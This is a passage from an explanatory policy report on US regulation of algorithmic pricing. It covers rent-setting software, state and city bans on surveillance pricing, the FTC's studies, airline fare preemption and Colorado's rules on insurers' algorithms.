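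The ruling shows a trade-off in the two state laws between ease of enforcement and protection from First Amendment challenges. Nobody has a First Amendment right to send a competitor a price as part of a conspiracy, so a statute that requires an agreement, as most of AB 325 does, is well protected. New York dropped that requirement to make its law easier to enforce, which left the law more open to challenge. A ban confined to confidential competitor data would probably fit its purpose better, and many legislators have drafted bills that way. *How U.S. States are Tackling Algorithmic Pricing* (Tan, 2025), a survey for Consumer Reports, found the phrase "nonpublic competitor data" in 15 of 26 state bills on rent-setting. Colorado's legislature passed a rent-software bill in 2025, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it.

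Cities acted before states did. San Francisco passed the first ban in 2024, and by July 2025 Tan counted seven more, in Berkeley, San Diego, Minneapolis, Jersey City, Philadelphia, Providence and Seattle. Berkeley began to reconsider its ban after RealPage sued, and the lawsuit also led Portland, Oregon, to pause its own proposal. Few city governments can afford to litigate a constitutional question on which New York State itself may lose.

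Members of Congress have introduced bills against algorithmic price coordination, but none has become law. The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, which Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in 2024, would presume that competitors have an agreement when the same algorithm, trained on nonpublic data, sets their prices, and it would treat that agreement as illegal per se. The presumption would supply the agreement among competitors that renters have struggled to prove, and it would apply in every industry and state. Sethi counted only eight cosponsors for the bill in mid-2025. In November 2025, Senators Ron Wyden and Peter Welch introduced the End Rent Fixing Act, which would ban the coordination of rents through a shared service and let tenants sue despite arbitration clauses.

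### The case for leaving the software alone

RealPage says its data have historically pushed rents down, according to The Real Deal's *RealPage settles antitrust lawsuit with DOJ* (2025). Its defenders argue that an empty apartment earns nothing, so a program that predicts demand well will lower the rent when a building is emptying and fill it sooner. Calder-Wang and Kim's evidence from slumps supports this argument. The defenders also say that rents are high mainly because cities have built too few homes, and that no pricing rule will change that shortage.

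The occupancy argument supports using pricing software but not pooling competitors' private leases, because a landlord can forecast demand from its own records and public listings. RealPage has agreed to work largely within those limits for up to seven years. If occupancy in its clients' buildings stays steady during that time, the confidential data were not needed to keep units filled. A noticeable fall would strengthen RealPage's case for using the data.

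Opponents of new statutes also argue that existing antitrust law is enough. Under laws more than a century old, the Justice Department has secured changes to RealPage's software and renters have won $360 million. Judges have also been able to distinguish a program that pools confidential data from one that doesn't. A broad statute could apply to a small landlord who uses a tool built on public listings, and the New York injunction supports this concern somewhat.

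But the old law worked slowly, and the federal judgment binds one company for a limited time. Sethi points to health insurance, where large insurers used a shared database called Ingenix until 2008 to hold down payments to doctors outside their networks, then agreed to abandon it for five years. After the five years, Sethi writes, MultiPlan hired many of the executives who had run Ingenix and built the pricing system that doctors are now suing over. A permanent rule against pricing on competitors' confidential data would prevent a repetition in housing, and either a state or Congress could enact one. The evidence for a rule against software that uses only public data is much weaker, because the studies of rents don't isolate that software's effect.

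## Prices set from a shopper's personal data

In surveillance pricing, a seller uses data about an individual to set the price that person sees. The Sherman Act's ban on price-fixing doesn't cover a seller that does this on its own, because the ban applies only to agreements. The renters who sued RealPage, for example, had to show that landlords had agreed with one another. The federal price-discrimination statute, the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, does little for shoppers because it mainly protects businesses whose rivals get a better deal from the same supplier. Surveillance pricing therefore falls mostly under consumer-protection law. Several states and cities have written new statutes about it since 2025, and the FTC proposed its own policy in August 2026.

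### Personal prices and changing prices

Hotels charge more on busy dates, and ride-hailing fares rise when many people want a car. Retailers call this dynamic pricing. Everyone who looks at the same moment sees the same price, and the seller doesn't need to know anything about them. Surveillance pricing uses what the seller knows about each shopper, so two people can see different prices for the same product at the same moment.

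*The Price is Right* (Spivack, 2026), a guide for retailers from the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, lists data that sellers can use, including past purchases, location, age, family status, phone type, items left in an online basket and where the cursor hovers. Retailers collect some of this themselves and get the rest from partners and data brokers.

Sellers charged people different prices long before software existed. Shopkeepers haggled with each customer until the nineteenth century, when American Quakers are supposed to have pioneered the fixed price, and cinemas still sell cheaper tickets to students. But anyone can see who qualifies for a student discount, while a shopper has no way to know that a program has guessed the most she would pay from her browsing.

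The same data can serve either kind of pricing. A ride-hailing app needs the rider's location to work out the length of the trip, which affects what the trip costs to provide. The New York City Council has cited a whistleblower who said that a large ride-hailing company charged more to riders whose phone batteries were low, because they might have no other way home. A low battery affects how badly the rider needs the ride, but not what it costs to provide. A simple ban on using personal data in pricing would cover both uses, so legislators have had to write exceptions.

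### Two shoppers and a $4 product

Whether personalized prices hurt shoppers depends on who would buy without them. Suppose a product costs a shop $4 to supply, two shoppers want one each, and the shop knows the most each would pay.

| The most each shopper would pay | One price for both | Personal prices |
|---|---|---|
| $10 and $8 | Both pay $8; the shop earns $8 | They pay $10 and $8; the shop earns $10 |
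| $10 and $6 | One pays $10 and the other buys nothing; the shop earns $6 | They pay $10 and $6; the shop earns $8 |

If one shopper would pay $10 and the other $8, the shop's best single price is $8, because two sales at a profit of $4 each earn more than one sale at a profit of $6. With personal prices, the shop charges the first shopper $10 and earns an extra $2. The second shopper still pays $8.

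Suppose one shopper would pay $10 and another $6 for an item that costs the shop $4. If the shop has to set a single price, it earns $6 by selling only to the first shopper at $10, or $4 by selling to both at $6, so it charges $10. With personal prices, it can still charge the first shopper $10 and also sell to the second at $6. The first shopper is no worse off, and the second can now buy. The second gains very little if the shop has guessed her limit exactly. Real sellers guess less accurately, though, and she is better off if the shop sets the price a little low to avoid losing the sale.

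The table has only one shop. If a rival next door charged everyone $7, the first shop couldn't get $10 from anybody who knew about it. The economists Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou modelled such competition in a 2024 paper. In their model, personal prices help consumers overall when most potential buyers already buy from someone, because sellers then have to compete for each customer separately. When high prices keep many buyers out of the market, personal prices help sellers at consumers' expense. Consumers can do worse still when only some sellers have the data. Hepner (2026), in *Testimony of Lee A. Hepner*, stressed that last result to a Senate subcommittee but left out the case in which consumers gain. He is a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate power and has helped draft bans.

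In a field experiment, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra of the University of Chicago randomly varied the monthly fee that ZipRecruiter, an online jobs board, quoted to new business customers. They used the results to build a model that set each customer's fee from its characteristics, then tested the model on more customers. They estimated that personal fees raised profits by 19 percent over the best single fee. More than 60 percent of customers were better off than under the single fee, but customers as a group were worse off because the others paid so much more. These customers were businesses buying a monthly service, so the proportions may be quite different for people buying groceries.

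Dubé and three other colleagues also tested the effect of competition by sending phone users in China coupons of varying value for two rival cinemas. Each cinema could raise its profit by offering discounts to people near the other one, but the gain shrank when both did.

### How much of it is there?

The experiments show that personalized prices can be profitable. It is harder to find out how often American stores use them, because each shopper sees only their own price.

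In July 2024 the FTC, then under Lina Khan, ordered eight companies that sell or advise on pricing technology, including Mastercard and JPMorgan Chase, to describe their products. It published preliminary findings in January 2025, three days before the change of president. Grocers, clothing companies and other sellers were using outside firms to tailor online prices to shoppers' locations, browsing histories and how long they left goods in their baskets, according to the Associated Press report *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (Durbin, 2026). The pricing firms had at least 250 clients in total.

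These findings show that companies buy these tools, but not how many shoppers paid more or how much more they paid. The FTC is not allowed to publish companies' confidential data, so its staff illustrated the findings with invented shoppers, such as a new parent who sees the expensive baby thermometers first. Showing a shopper more expensive products is also different from raising the price of a given product, though it can cost her as much. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted against releasing the findings, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Releases Initial Findings on Surveillance Pricing Study*. Under his leadership, the agency soon cancelled the public comment period, which Spivack took to mean that the study was probably over.

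In September 2025, Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive economic policy group, had 437 volunteers in four cities add the same groceries to Instacart baskets, from the same shop at the same time. About three-quarters of the products had more than one price, and some volunteers saw prices 23 percent higher than others did. Gaps of that size could add roughly $1,200 a year to a four-person household's grocery bill, according to the NYC Food Policy Center's *New York Takes On Surveillance and Dynamic Pricing*.

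The test did not show that personal data caused the differences. Instacart replied that it had been running price tests, which assign prices to shoppers at random, and that critics were confusing these with surveillance pricing. If Instacart is right, the $1,200 figure is too high for most families, because a household that gets a high price on eggs one week may get a low one the next. Instacart stopped the tests in December 2025. Hepner concedes a "significant kernel of truth" in its reply, but says a customer who pays more than her neighbour hardly cares which method the shop used. A ban on pricing from personal data would have left these tests legal.

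The clearest American enforcement case dates from 2022, when Target paid $5 million to settle a suit by seven California district attorneys. They alleged that its app raised prices when a customer's phone came close to a store. Some products went up by as much as $100, apparently because someone who has already driven to Target is unlikely to shop elsewhere. The prosecutors did not need a statute on algorithms, because they relied on state laws against false advertising and against charging more than the lowest posted price. Because the case settled, no judge ruled on whether location-based prices are illegal.

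A San Francisco news site found in 2025 that it could get lower prices for the same New York hotel rooms by making its browser appear to be in Phoenix. This is good evidence that prices varied by location, but not that they depended on more personal data. Many people suspect grocers, ride-hailing companies and airlines of using such data to set prices, but the public evidence is limited, as Smalley (2026) acknowledges in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*. Legislators have acted mostly in response to what the technology could do.

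### New York's warning label

In May 2025, New York passed the first American statute on personalized pricing, the Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act. If a business sets a price with an algorithm that uses a consumer's personal data, it must display this sentence with the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The act doesn't limit what a business may charge.

The act exempts insurers and financial institutions that other laws regulate. It also exempts discounts on existing subscriptions, and fares that a ride-hailing company calculates from the distance and duration of the trip. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act. The attorney general must first send a letter that gives the business a chance to comply, and can then ask a court for up to $1,000 per violation.

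The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued on First Amendment grounds before the act took effect. It argued that the label would force shops to disparage their own prices, many of which were discounts. The attorney general, Letitia James, held off enforcement during the case. In October 2025 Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed *National Retail Federation v. James*, finding that the state had a legitimate interest in informing customers about prices, according to King & Spalding's *Federal and State Lawmakers Take Aim at Surveillance Pricing Practices* (2026). He applied the lenient *Zauderer* test because the label is true of every price that requires it. The act took effect on November 10.

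A year later, Judge Caproni of the same federal court blocked New York's law on rent-setting software. The two rulings are easy to reconcile because the pricing act requires sellers to add a true sentence to their own prices, while the rent law suresses a recommendation. States that want to regulate pricing software are safer requiring disclosure, provided that the disclosure is short and factual.

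It may also achieve less, because everyone whose price the algorithm sets sees the same sentence. A shopper paying $10 can't tell that someone else is paying $8, or which of her data raised the price. In February 2026, Spivack found the disclosure on Target's website in a menu that opened only when a customer clicked a small icon next to the price. The R Street Institute's *States Should Stop Trying to Regulate AI Pricing* (2026), an essay from a free-market think tank, predicts that shoppers will tire of such notices as Europeans have tired of cookie pop-ups.

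In June 2026 subscribers to The Washington Post filed a class action in the District of Columbia, alleging that the newspaper had used personal data to work out how much more each of them would pay. Hepner traces the allegations to the disclosure that New York requires. Consumers cannot enforce the New York statute themselves, and the plaintiffs are suing under general consumer-protection law. James used the act in January 2026 to demand information from Instacart by letter.

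### From labels to bans

A label leaves the $10 price in place, and many legislators want to ban such prices. Maryland was the first state to pass a ban. Governor Wes Moore signed its Protection From Predatory Pricing Act on April 28, 2026, and the local news site Hoodline (2026) describes it as a law on grocery prices. Connecticut also passed a ban in the first half of the year, and New Jersey had one by November.

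Supporters of bans disagree about whether these laws count as bans. Consumer Reports' *New York legislature passes key bill to curb personalized pricing* (2026) counts Maryland and Connecticut as the first two states to act. Two months later, Hepner told the Senate subcommittee that no ban had yet become law. In his view, Maryland's act "only purports to address surveillance pricing" and damages the state's older consumer-protection statute. He preferred a Colorado bill that covered wages as well as prices, but the governor vetoed it.

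Unlike some other states, California had not banned surveillance pricing by November 2026. A 2025 bill, AB 446, would have prohibited prices based on personal information that a business had gathered electronically, but it failed to pass that year after retailers and technology companies warned that it would end personal discounts. In January 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sent inquiries to grocers, hotels and other retailers under the state's existing privacy act, whose regulations require businesses to use personal information in ways that consumers would reasonably expect. A customer who gives a shop her address for a delivery may not expect the shop to infer her income from it. If courts accept that argument, California could restrict surveillance pricing without passing a statute about prices.

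Seattle enacted the first city ban in October 2026, and New York City's council passed its own bill on November 12 by 44 votes to 5. *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026) forbids any business, online or in person, from charging customers different prices for the same thing when an algorithm sets those prices "completely or in part" from personal data. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection would enforce the ban, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. Loyalty schemes, two-for-one offers and discounts for groups such as veterans and students would stay legal. Mayor Zohran Mamdani praised the bill but had neither signed nor vetoed it by early December.

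New York State's legislature passed its own ban, the One Fair Price Act, in June. Campbell (2026), in *NY lawmakers vote to ban 'surveillance pricing,' but digital price tags survive*, reported that legislators left shops free to use electronic shelf labels, which make it easy to change prices often but show everyone in the aisle the same price. The state bill exempts insurers, lending decisions based on creditworthiness, and prices that other laws authorise. The attorney general, whose office helped write the bill, would enforce it. As of November 19, Governor Kathy Hochul was still deciding whether to sign it, according to Clark (2026), in *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*. Supporters fear that she will sign the bill but insist on amendments that weaken it, as New York governors often do.

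These bans may be easier to defend in court than New York's label requirement was. The Future of Privacy Forum's *A Price to Pay* observes that they don't make sellers display a statement written by the government. The Supreme Court has also treated ordinary limits on what a shop may charge as regulation of conduct, not speech. An online retailer in Ohio could object that New York City is regulating business outside its borders, but after *Ross* that objection is weak if the city regulates only sales to New Yorkers.

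The city's rule could still change prices elsewhere. Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, told Smalley that companies that have to rebuild their pricing for New York may decide to do it for the whole country. Consumers in states with no law would then get the protection without having voted for it, including those who would have paid less under personalized prices.

### The quarrel over discounts

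Business associations have focused on that second group. The Business Council of New York State launched a six-figure advertising campaign in November 2026, arguing that the state bill would stop companies from offering some discounts to particular customers. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for technology companies, told the city council that its definition would cover everyday offers that make groceries cheaper.

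James's spokeswoman replied that voters had just delivered "a mandate for affordability" and that the Business Council should bring its questions to her office. That doesn't answer the objection, but the bill partly does. According to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026), it protects loyalty programmes, memberships and discounts for groups such as teachers and older people. These offers must be open on the same terms to everyone who meets clearly disclosed conditions, and they can't depend on surveillance data about an individual. The New York City Council defends its own bill in the same way.

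The Business Council is nevertheless right about some discounts. If the shopper who would pay no more than $6 is a student, the shop can sell to her by advertising a student price. But if the shop knows only from her browsing that she is hesitating, it can't make her a private offer, and she goes without. Retailers also send coupons to customers who haven't bought anything for months. Under the state bill, a retailer might have to announce that offer and its conditions to everyone, and some customers would then stop buying for months to get the coupon.

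Hepner argues that exempting all discounts would let shops evade the ban. A shop with one customer who would pay $10 and another who would pay $8 could post a price of $12, then give the first a "personal discount" of $2 and the second a discount of $4. Nobody would pay the posted price, and the shop would charge each customer the most she would pay. This argument is strong, and it explains why the bills' treatment of an offer depends on whether it is public and uniform instead of whether it lowers the price.

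One possible compromise is to allow private discounts from a price that many people actually pay. Several states already police invented reference prices. A Massachusetts regulation, for example, protects a seller that can show it charged the comparison price in at least 40 percent of sales over the previous six months. A ban with a similar exemption would allow the hesitant shopper's $6 offer but stop the shop with the $12 sign. Shops would have to keep good records, and someone would have to check them. A shop could still raise its posted price somewhat to make room for the discounts.

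Consumer groups put less weight on these trade-offs because they object to the surveillance as well as the price. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) supported the city's ban, arguing that companies can now set each customer's price at the most an algorithm estimates she will pay. A ban also gives sellers less reason to collect the data. The two-shopper example omits that benefit, as well as the resentment many people feel when they learn that a neighbour paid less.

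Differences between the rules are a separate problem. The Partnership for New York City, which represents large employers, pointed out in its *Partnership Testimony on Surveillance Pricing* (2026) that the city and state bills define the practice differently and allow different discounts, and that both governments could penalise the same sale. It predicted that businesses would avoid the risk by ending all data-based offers to New Yorkers. Some probably would, but the conflict it describes is between a city and its own state, and the state could resolve it without help from Congress.

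### What federal law can reach

R Street would prefer that most states not regulate this kind of pricing. It counts more than 50 bills in 24 states in 2025, each with its own definitions, and argues that some were so broad that they would have covered happy hours. A Maine bill would have stopped grocers and restaurants from changing prices as demand changed. R Street expects competition to deal with bad pricing, since rivals can win over overcharged customers, and expects shoppers to use AI agents to find better deals. It says any further oversight should generally come from federal antitrust officials, with existing consumer-protection law as a backstop.

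The criticism of loose drafting is fair, as the Maine bill shows. Relying on antitrust law works better for RealPage than for surveillance pricing, because a single shop that studies its own customers has made no agreement with a competitor. Rhodes and Zhou's model and the cinema experiment both suggest that competition restrains personal prices. It works less well when customers can't find out what others are paying, and R Street's essay covers this secrecy less than any other part of the practice.

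Existing consumer-protection law can address the secret use of personal data to set prices. On August 19, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement under Section 5, the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Where consumers reasonably expect that a price won't depend on their personal data, a company that uses the data to set it would have to disclose this "clearly and conspicuously" and name the types of data involved, or risk an enforcement action. Naming the types of data goes further than New York's label requires. The policy would also apply in every state, including the many that have passed no law on such pricing.

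But the FTC's proposal acknowledges that Congress hasn't given the agency authority to prohibit personalised pricing in all circumstances, according to InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* (2026). A shop that discloses the practice could keep charging different shoppers $10 and $8. The FTC's remedies are also modest, since it generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 and, after *AMG*, has trouble getting refunds. New York City could seek up to $1,000 for each violation, including the first.

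The proposal wouldn't displace any state law, since it is neither a statute nor a regulation. According to Skadden's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026), a final version may guide how state consumer-protection statutes are read. In states whose judges follow the FTC's view of what is deceptive, an attorney general could then sue over secret personal prices under existing law, and consumers often could too.

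Only Congress could ban the practice nationwide. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Ruben Gallego, both Democrats, have introduced general bans, and other Democrats have proposed one for grocery shops. None has passed. According to King & Spalding, no Republican had sponsored or cosponsored such a bill by March 2026, though several have since taken up the subject. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who had already criticised airlines for using personal data to price seats, chaired the August hearing at which Hepner testified. James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026), opened an inquiry in March with letters to Instacart, Uber, Lyft and two travel companies. In September he praised the FTC's proposal.

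On October 28 the FTC (2026) began a second study by ordering Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target to explain how they set prices. Those that use gig workers must also explain how they set pay. Smalley (2026), in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*, reports that the ride-hailing and delivery companies must hand over the "inputs, tools and procedures" they use to adjust individuals' prices and pay. The companies have 45 days to answer, according to Faye James's *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (2026), and the FTC can go to court if they refuse. The orders do not accuse any company of breaking the law.

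The 2024 orders went to firms that supply pricing tools. The new orders go mostly to companies that set prices for the public. Their answers could show whether personal prices are common, and whether they more often resemble the $8 shopper's market or the $6 shopper's. A state attorney general can also demand documents, but would struggle to gather similar information from nine national companies. The FTC's weakness is a lack of continuity. It opened one study in 2024, let it lapse under new leadership in 2025 and started another in 2026, while New York's disclosure act remained law for the second half of that period.

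## Airline fares and insurance premiums: two prices Congress has already assigned

Three of the nine companies that the FTC ordered in October 2026 to explain their prices are airlines (Delta, United and JetBlue). If their answers show that an airline sets fares from passengers' personal data, New York's ban on the practice would not help passengers, even if the governor signs it, because Congress barred states in 1978 from regulating airline fares. In 1945, however, Congress left insurance premiums mainly to the states, and Colorado has used that authority to write detailed rules for insurers' algorithms.

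### How the states lost airline fares

The federal government began controlling fares to rescue airlines, which lost money during the Great Depression, as Sitaraman (2025) told a Senate committee. From 1938, a federal board decided who could fly between states and what they could charge. The board did not regulate airlines that stayed within one state. Pacific Southwest, flying within California, and Southwest, flying within Texas, charged roughly half the federal fare for a similar distance, which helped persuade Congress that competition would work.

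The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out federal control of fares. To stop the states from bringing regulation back, it also barred them and their cities from enforcing any law "related to a price, route, or service" of an airline. The ban also covers flights within a single state, such as one from Buffalo to New York City.

State attorneys general tested the clause by applying general consumer protection law to misleading fare advertisements. In 1987 their national association published guidelines on how airlines should advertise surcharges, among other things, and Texas threatened to sue airlines that ignored them. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 for the airlines. It read the clause to cover any state law with "a connection with, or reference to" fares, including consumer statutes that aren't specific to airlines. Advertising rules met that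 test because they affect how airlines compete on price. The Court left room only for laws with a remote effect on fares, such as a state gambling ban.

Three years later the Court let passengers sue an airline for breaking its own promises, but not under a state consumer-fraud act. *Northwest v. Ginsberg* (2014) showed how narrow that exception is. Northwest had expelled a Minnesota rabbi, Binyomin Ginsberg, from its frequent-flyer programme, saying he complained too often. The programme's terms let the airline expel members for abuse "in its sole judgment". Ginsberg argued that Minnesota law required the airline to use that judgment in good faith. A unanimous Court rejected the claim because Minnesota imposed the duty whether or not the parties had agreed to it, and because frequent-flyer miles affect what a member pays. The justices suggested Ginsberg could complain to the Department of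 Transportation.

Airlines still use the clause against bills that have little to do with fares. In April 2026 their trade association, Airlines for America (2026), asked Minnesota legislators to withdraw a bill on flight crews and aircraft servicing. The association cited a 2008 ruling against a New York law that required airlines to provide food, water and working toilets during long delays on the tarmac.

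### Delta and Fetcherr

In July 2025 Delta's president, Glen Hauenstein, told investors that AI software from the Israeli company Fetcherr set prices for about 3 percent of the airline's domestic network, and that he wanted to raise that to 20 percent by the end of the year. Within days, three Democratic senators wrote to Delta. They warned that fares could rise to each passenger's "pain point" and asked what data went into the system (Senator Warner's office, 2025).

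The senators had only suggestive evidence. Fetcherr's chief executive had said the company trained its technology on "all the data we can get our hands on", and an investor had praised the prospect of matching each passenger's "personal demand curve". Neither remark shows that Delta gave the software anyone's personal data. The senators also repeated an impossible figure from Fetcherr's website, that AI could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to aviation profits. The world's airlines take in only about $1 trillion a year in total revenue.

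Delta (2025) replied that it had never used personal data to set individual prices and had no plans to. It said that Fetcherr's software forecast demand from aggregated data, that human analysts oversaw the software's recommendations, and that Fetcherr received no personal information. Delta also said that it files its fares publicly several times a day through ATPCO, which distributes fare data for the industry, and that customers can see prices without signing in.

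This is a specific denial, and public filing gives outsiders some way to check it. But it doesn't settle what the software could do later. In a letter, Warner, Hawley and colleagues (2025) quoted Fetcherr as describing prices that account for a customer's "lifetime value" and past purchases. Another letter, published in November 2025 by Representative Chuy García's office (2025), complained that Delta had not answered the senators' substantive questions, such as how many passengers a day saw fares influenced by the system.

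Aggregated data can also raise what a desperate traveller pays. Airlines have long charged more for late bookings, partly because people who book late often have to travel. A person flying to a funeral pays the higher fare even if the airline knows nothing about the death. A ban on using personal data would not affect that fare.

The dispute resurfaced in April 2026, when a customer complained on X that a JetBlue fare had jumped $230 in a day while he was trying to get to a funeral. JetBlue's account advised him to clear his cookies or use a private browser window. The airline deleted the reply and called it a mistake. Mayer Brown's *New Class Action Targets "Surveillance Pricing"* (2026) describes the class action that passengers filed four days after the exchange. In their complaint, the passengers concede that surveillance pricing is legal but challenge the secret collection of data.

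### What a state could still reach

The 1978 act displaces only state law, so it does not block the claim against JetBlue under the federal wiretap statute, which allows damages of $10,000 or more per person. The other two claims rest on New York's consumer-protection statutes, and JetBlue can answer them with *Morales* and the 1995 decision on consumer-fraud claims.

The same cases would probably defeat a state ban on personalized fares. They would also threaten New York's existing label requirement as applied to airlines, since *Morales* concerned what airlines must tell customers about prices. A passenger would have a better case if an airline had promised in its contract not to use her data and then did. A general privacy law that limits how all websites track visitors might also survive because its effect on fares is indirect, but a court could rule differently if an attorney general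 used the law to challenge a price. States can still regulate other things airlines sell, such as hotel rooms.

Federal antitrust law still applies to fares. In a proposed class action described in Law360's *Airlines Hit With Broad Antitrust Suit Over Price Info Exchange*, ticket buyers allege that Delta, United, JetBlue and other airlines kept fares high by sharing confidential pricing data through ATPCO. Delta cites its ATPCO filings as evidence that it treats customers fairly, because every customer can get the filed fare. The buyers' theory is closer to the one in the case against RealPage, and it could succeed even if no airline has used a passenger's personal data.

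### One regulator, if it acts

The Department of Transportation can forbid unfair or deceptive practices by airlines, order them to file special reports, and fine them. It would be easy for the department to show deception if an airline falsely said that its fares don't depend on personal data. A case against an airline that disclosed its use of personal data to set fares would be harder, because the department would have to show that the practice was unfair.

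Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in August 2025 that he would investigate any airline that priced seats according to who the passenger was. Eight months later the National Consumers League (2026) and six other groups were still urging him to investigate. They asked him to find out how often fares change and what consumer data the airlines use. In their letter they went further than the senators had in theirs, calling dynamic pricing unfair even when everyone on the flight faces the same increase, because travellers can't avoid it. This legal theory is harder to defend than the request for information, because it would make it unfair to charge more as a plane fills up, an ordinary practice that also keeps some seats free for people who book late.

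The FTC can't readily take the department's place. Its October orders can compel airlines to supply information, but the FTC Act exempts airlines from Section 5, so the commission's proposed policy on personalized pricing wouldn't bind them. Delta responded to the orders by reissuing its 2025 denial, according to *FTC orders companies including Delta to turn over data on personalized pricing* (Wenk, 2026).

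Maharishi's *Trump Administration Moves to Repeal Obama's Airfare Transparency Rule* (2026) reports that the Department of Transportation proposed in July to drop its 2011 requirements that airlines prominently advertise the full fare, including taxes and fees. If the department repeals them, states cannot write their own version for airlines, because state attorneys general lost that power in *Morales*.

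### Why insurance went the other way

States were regulating insurers before the Civil War, and in *Paul v. Virginia* (1869) the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's licensing law for out-of-state insurers, holding that an insurance policy was not interstate commerce. For the next 75 years the states regulated insurers with little federal interference. Then the Justice Department prosecuted an association of fire insurers for fixing rates across six southern states, and in 1944 the Court held that insurance was interstate commerce. The ruling exposed insurers to the Sherman Act and put state regulation and taxes in doubt.

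Congress restored the states' position within a year. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 declares state regulation of insurance to be in the public interest. It also reverses the usual rule of preemption, so a federal statute doesn't override a state law regulating the business of insurance unless the federal statute "specifically relates to the business of insurance". Federal antitrust law applies to insurance only where the states don't regulate it, except that it also covers boycotts and, since 2021, health insurance.

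The states' long history of regulating insurance therefore did not protect them in court, but it did persuade Congress to leave insurance to them. Congress could have decided otherwise, as it did for airlines.

The states' authority has one large gap. A 1974 federal statute on employee benefits exempts health plans from state insurance law when the employer pays workers' medical claims itself instead of buying insurance. Most American workers with health coverage from an employer are in such a plan.

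### Colorado's rules for insurers' data

Insurers can charge people of different races different prices without asking about race. Credit scores, for example, can help predict claims but also differ on average between racial groups. Colorado's SB 21-169, summarised in the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), bars insurers from unfairly discriminating by race, sex, disability, religion and several other traits. The ban also covers discrimination through outside data and the algorithms that use it, but the act leaves the details to rules written by the state's insurance commissioner.

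Under the act, unequal results are unlawful only if the harm to a protected group exceeds what the data's connection with insurance losses can justify. Suppose drivers with low credit scores cost a car insurer 10 percent more in claims, and Black drivers are more likely to have low scores. Charging everyone with a low score 10 percent more would hurt Black drivers disproportionately but would probably be lawful. If the insurer charged everyone with a low score 30 percent more, it would have to justify the other 20 percentage points. The test resembles the business-necessity defence in employment law, but insurers have far more data on losses than most employers have on job performance.

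The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) covers individual life insurance, private car insurance and health benefit plans. Life insurers came under the first version in November 2023, and the division added car insurance and health benefit plans in October 2025. The regulation does not cover home insurance. It applies to outside data such as credit scores, shopping and social media habits, education, court records and, for car insurers, readings from devices that track driving.

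An insurer that uses such data must keep a current inventory of its data sources and models, explain what each is for, and check whether the models become less accurate over time. Its board of directors or a board committee must oversee the system. The insurer remains responsible for models it buys from vendors. It must give customers who complain enough information to do something about a bad decision. When a health insurer uses an algorithm to help decide whether to refuse a treatment, a doctor or other provider must take final responsibility for the decision.

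Each company files a yearly report of at most ten pages. An officer must attest that the company complies or, if it does not, submit a plan to correct the problem. The division can fine an insurer or take away its licence.

### The missing test

These duties are meant to support statistical testing for discrimination by race, the only protected trait the regulation requires insurers to look for. Insurers usually don't record applicants' race, so in 2023 the Colorado Division of Insurance drafted a rule for life insurers that would have them estimate it from names and addresses.

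The method multiplies odds. Suppose an applicant has a surname whose holders are equally likely to be Black or white. Her first name is three times as common among Black people as among white people, and a Black person is twice as likely as a white person to live in her neighbourhood. The odds that she is Black are then six to one, a probability of about 86 percent. Such estimates are often wrong about individuals, but they can reveal a pattern across thousands of applications.

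Under the draft, a life insurer would compare its approval rates and prices across applicants' estimated races, after adjusting for differences such as age and tobacco use. If approval rates differed by five percentage points, or the price of a given amount of cover by 5 percent, the insurer would have to run a second round of tests to find the data responsible. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2023) noted that the proposal covered only race and ethnicity.

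Colorado still has no testing rule in force. On June 10, 2026, the division reissued a bulletin excusing life, car and health insurers from describing any such tests in their annual reports until it adopts a rule, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. Five years after the act passed, an insurer could satisfy the reporting rules without showing whether its prices were racially biased.

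The evidence on cost is also thin. Morelli's *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance* reports that the American Council of Life Insurers called an early draft of the rules unworkable and too prescriptive. The inventories and yearly reviews clearly take staff time, but the council objected before anyone had to comply, so it was predicting the burden. The law restricts what the division may disclose from insurers' filings, so outsiders have little way to find out whether any company has dropped a data source or changed a premium.

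### What uniformity and variety have bought

Airline passengers have gained something from a single national market, in which an airline can sell a ticket from Denver to Boston without checking whether Colorado and Massachusetts agree on how to price it. Fares have fallen by roughly half since 1978 after inflation, although they were already falling before Congress acted. But most of the benefit came from ending federal control of fares and routes, which doesn't show that the states also had to lose their power over deceptive airline advertising. They kept that power over hotels, shops and car dealers without fragmenting those markets.

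Thirty-eight attorneys general have asked Congress to let them enforce consumer protections for airline passengers, according to Travel Market Report's *New legislation to eliminate the airlines liability shield*. A Senate bill, the One Fair Price Act of 2025, would declare surveillance pricing by airlines unfair under federal law and let state attorneys general sue over it, so all fifty states could enforce a single national standard (Congress Docket, *A bill to prohibit certain uses of automated decision systems*). Chris Sununu, chief executive of Airlines for America, said in June 2026 that he would support banning the practice but insisted that no airline does it (Maharishi, 2026, *Airline Lobby Backs Ban on Surveillance Pricing*). If he is right, a federal ban would change little for airlines, but state enforcement would remove part of the protection they won in *Morales*.

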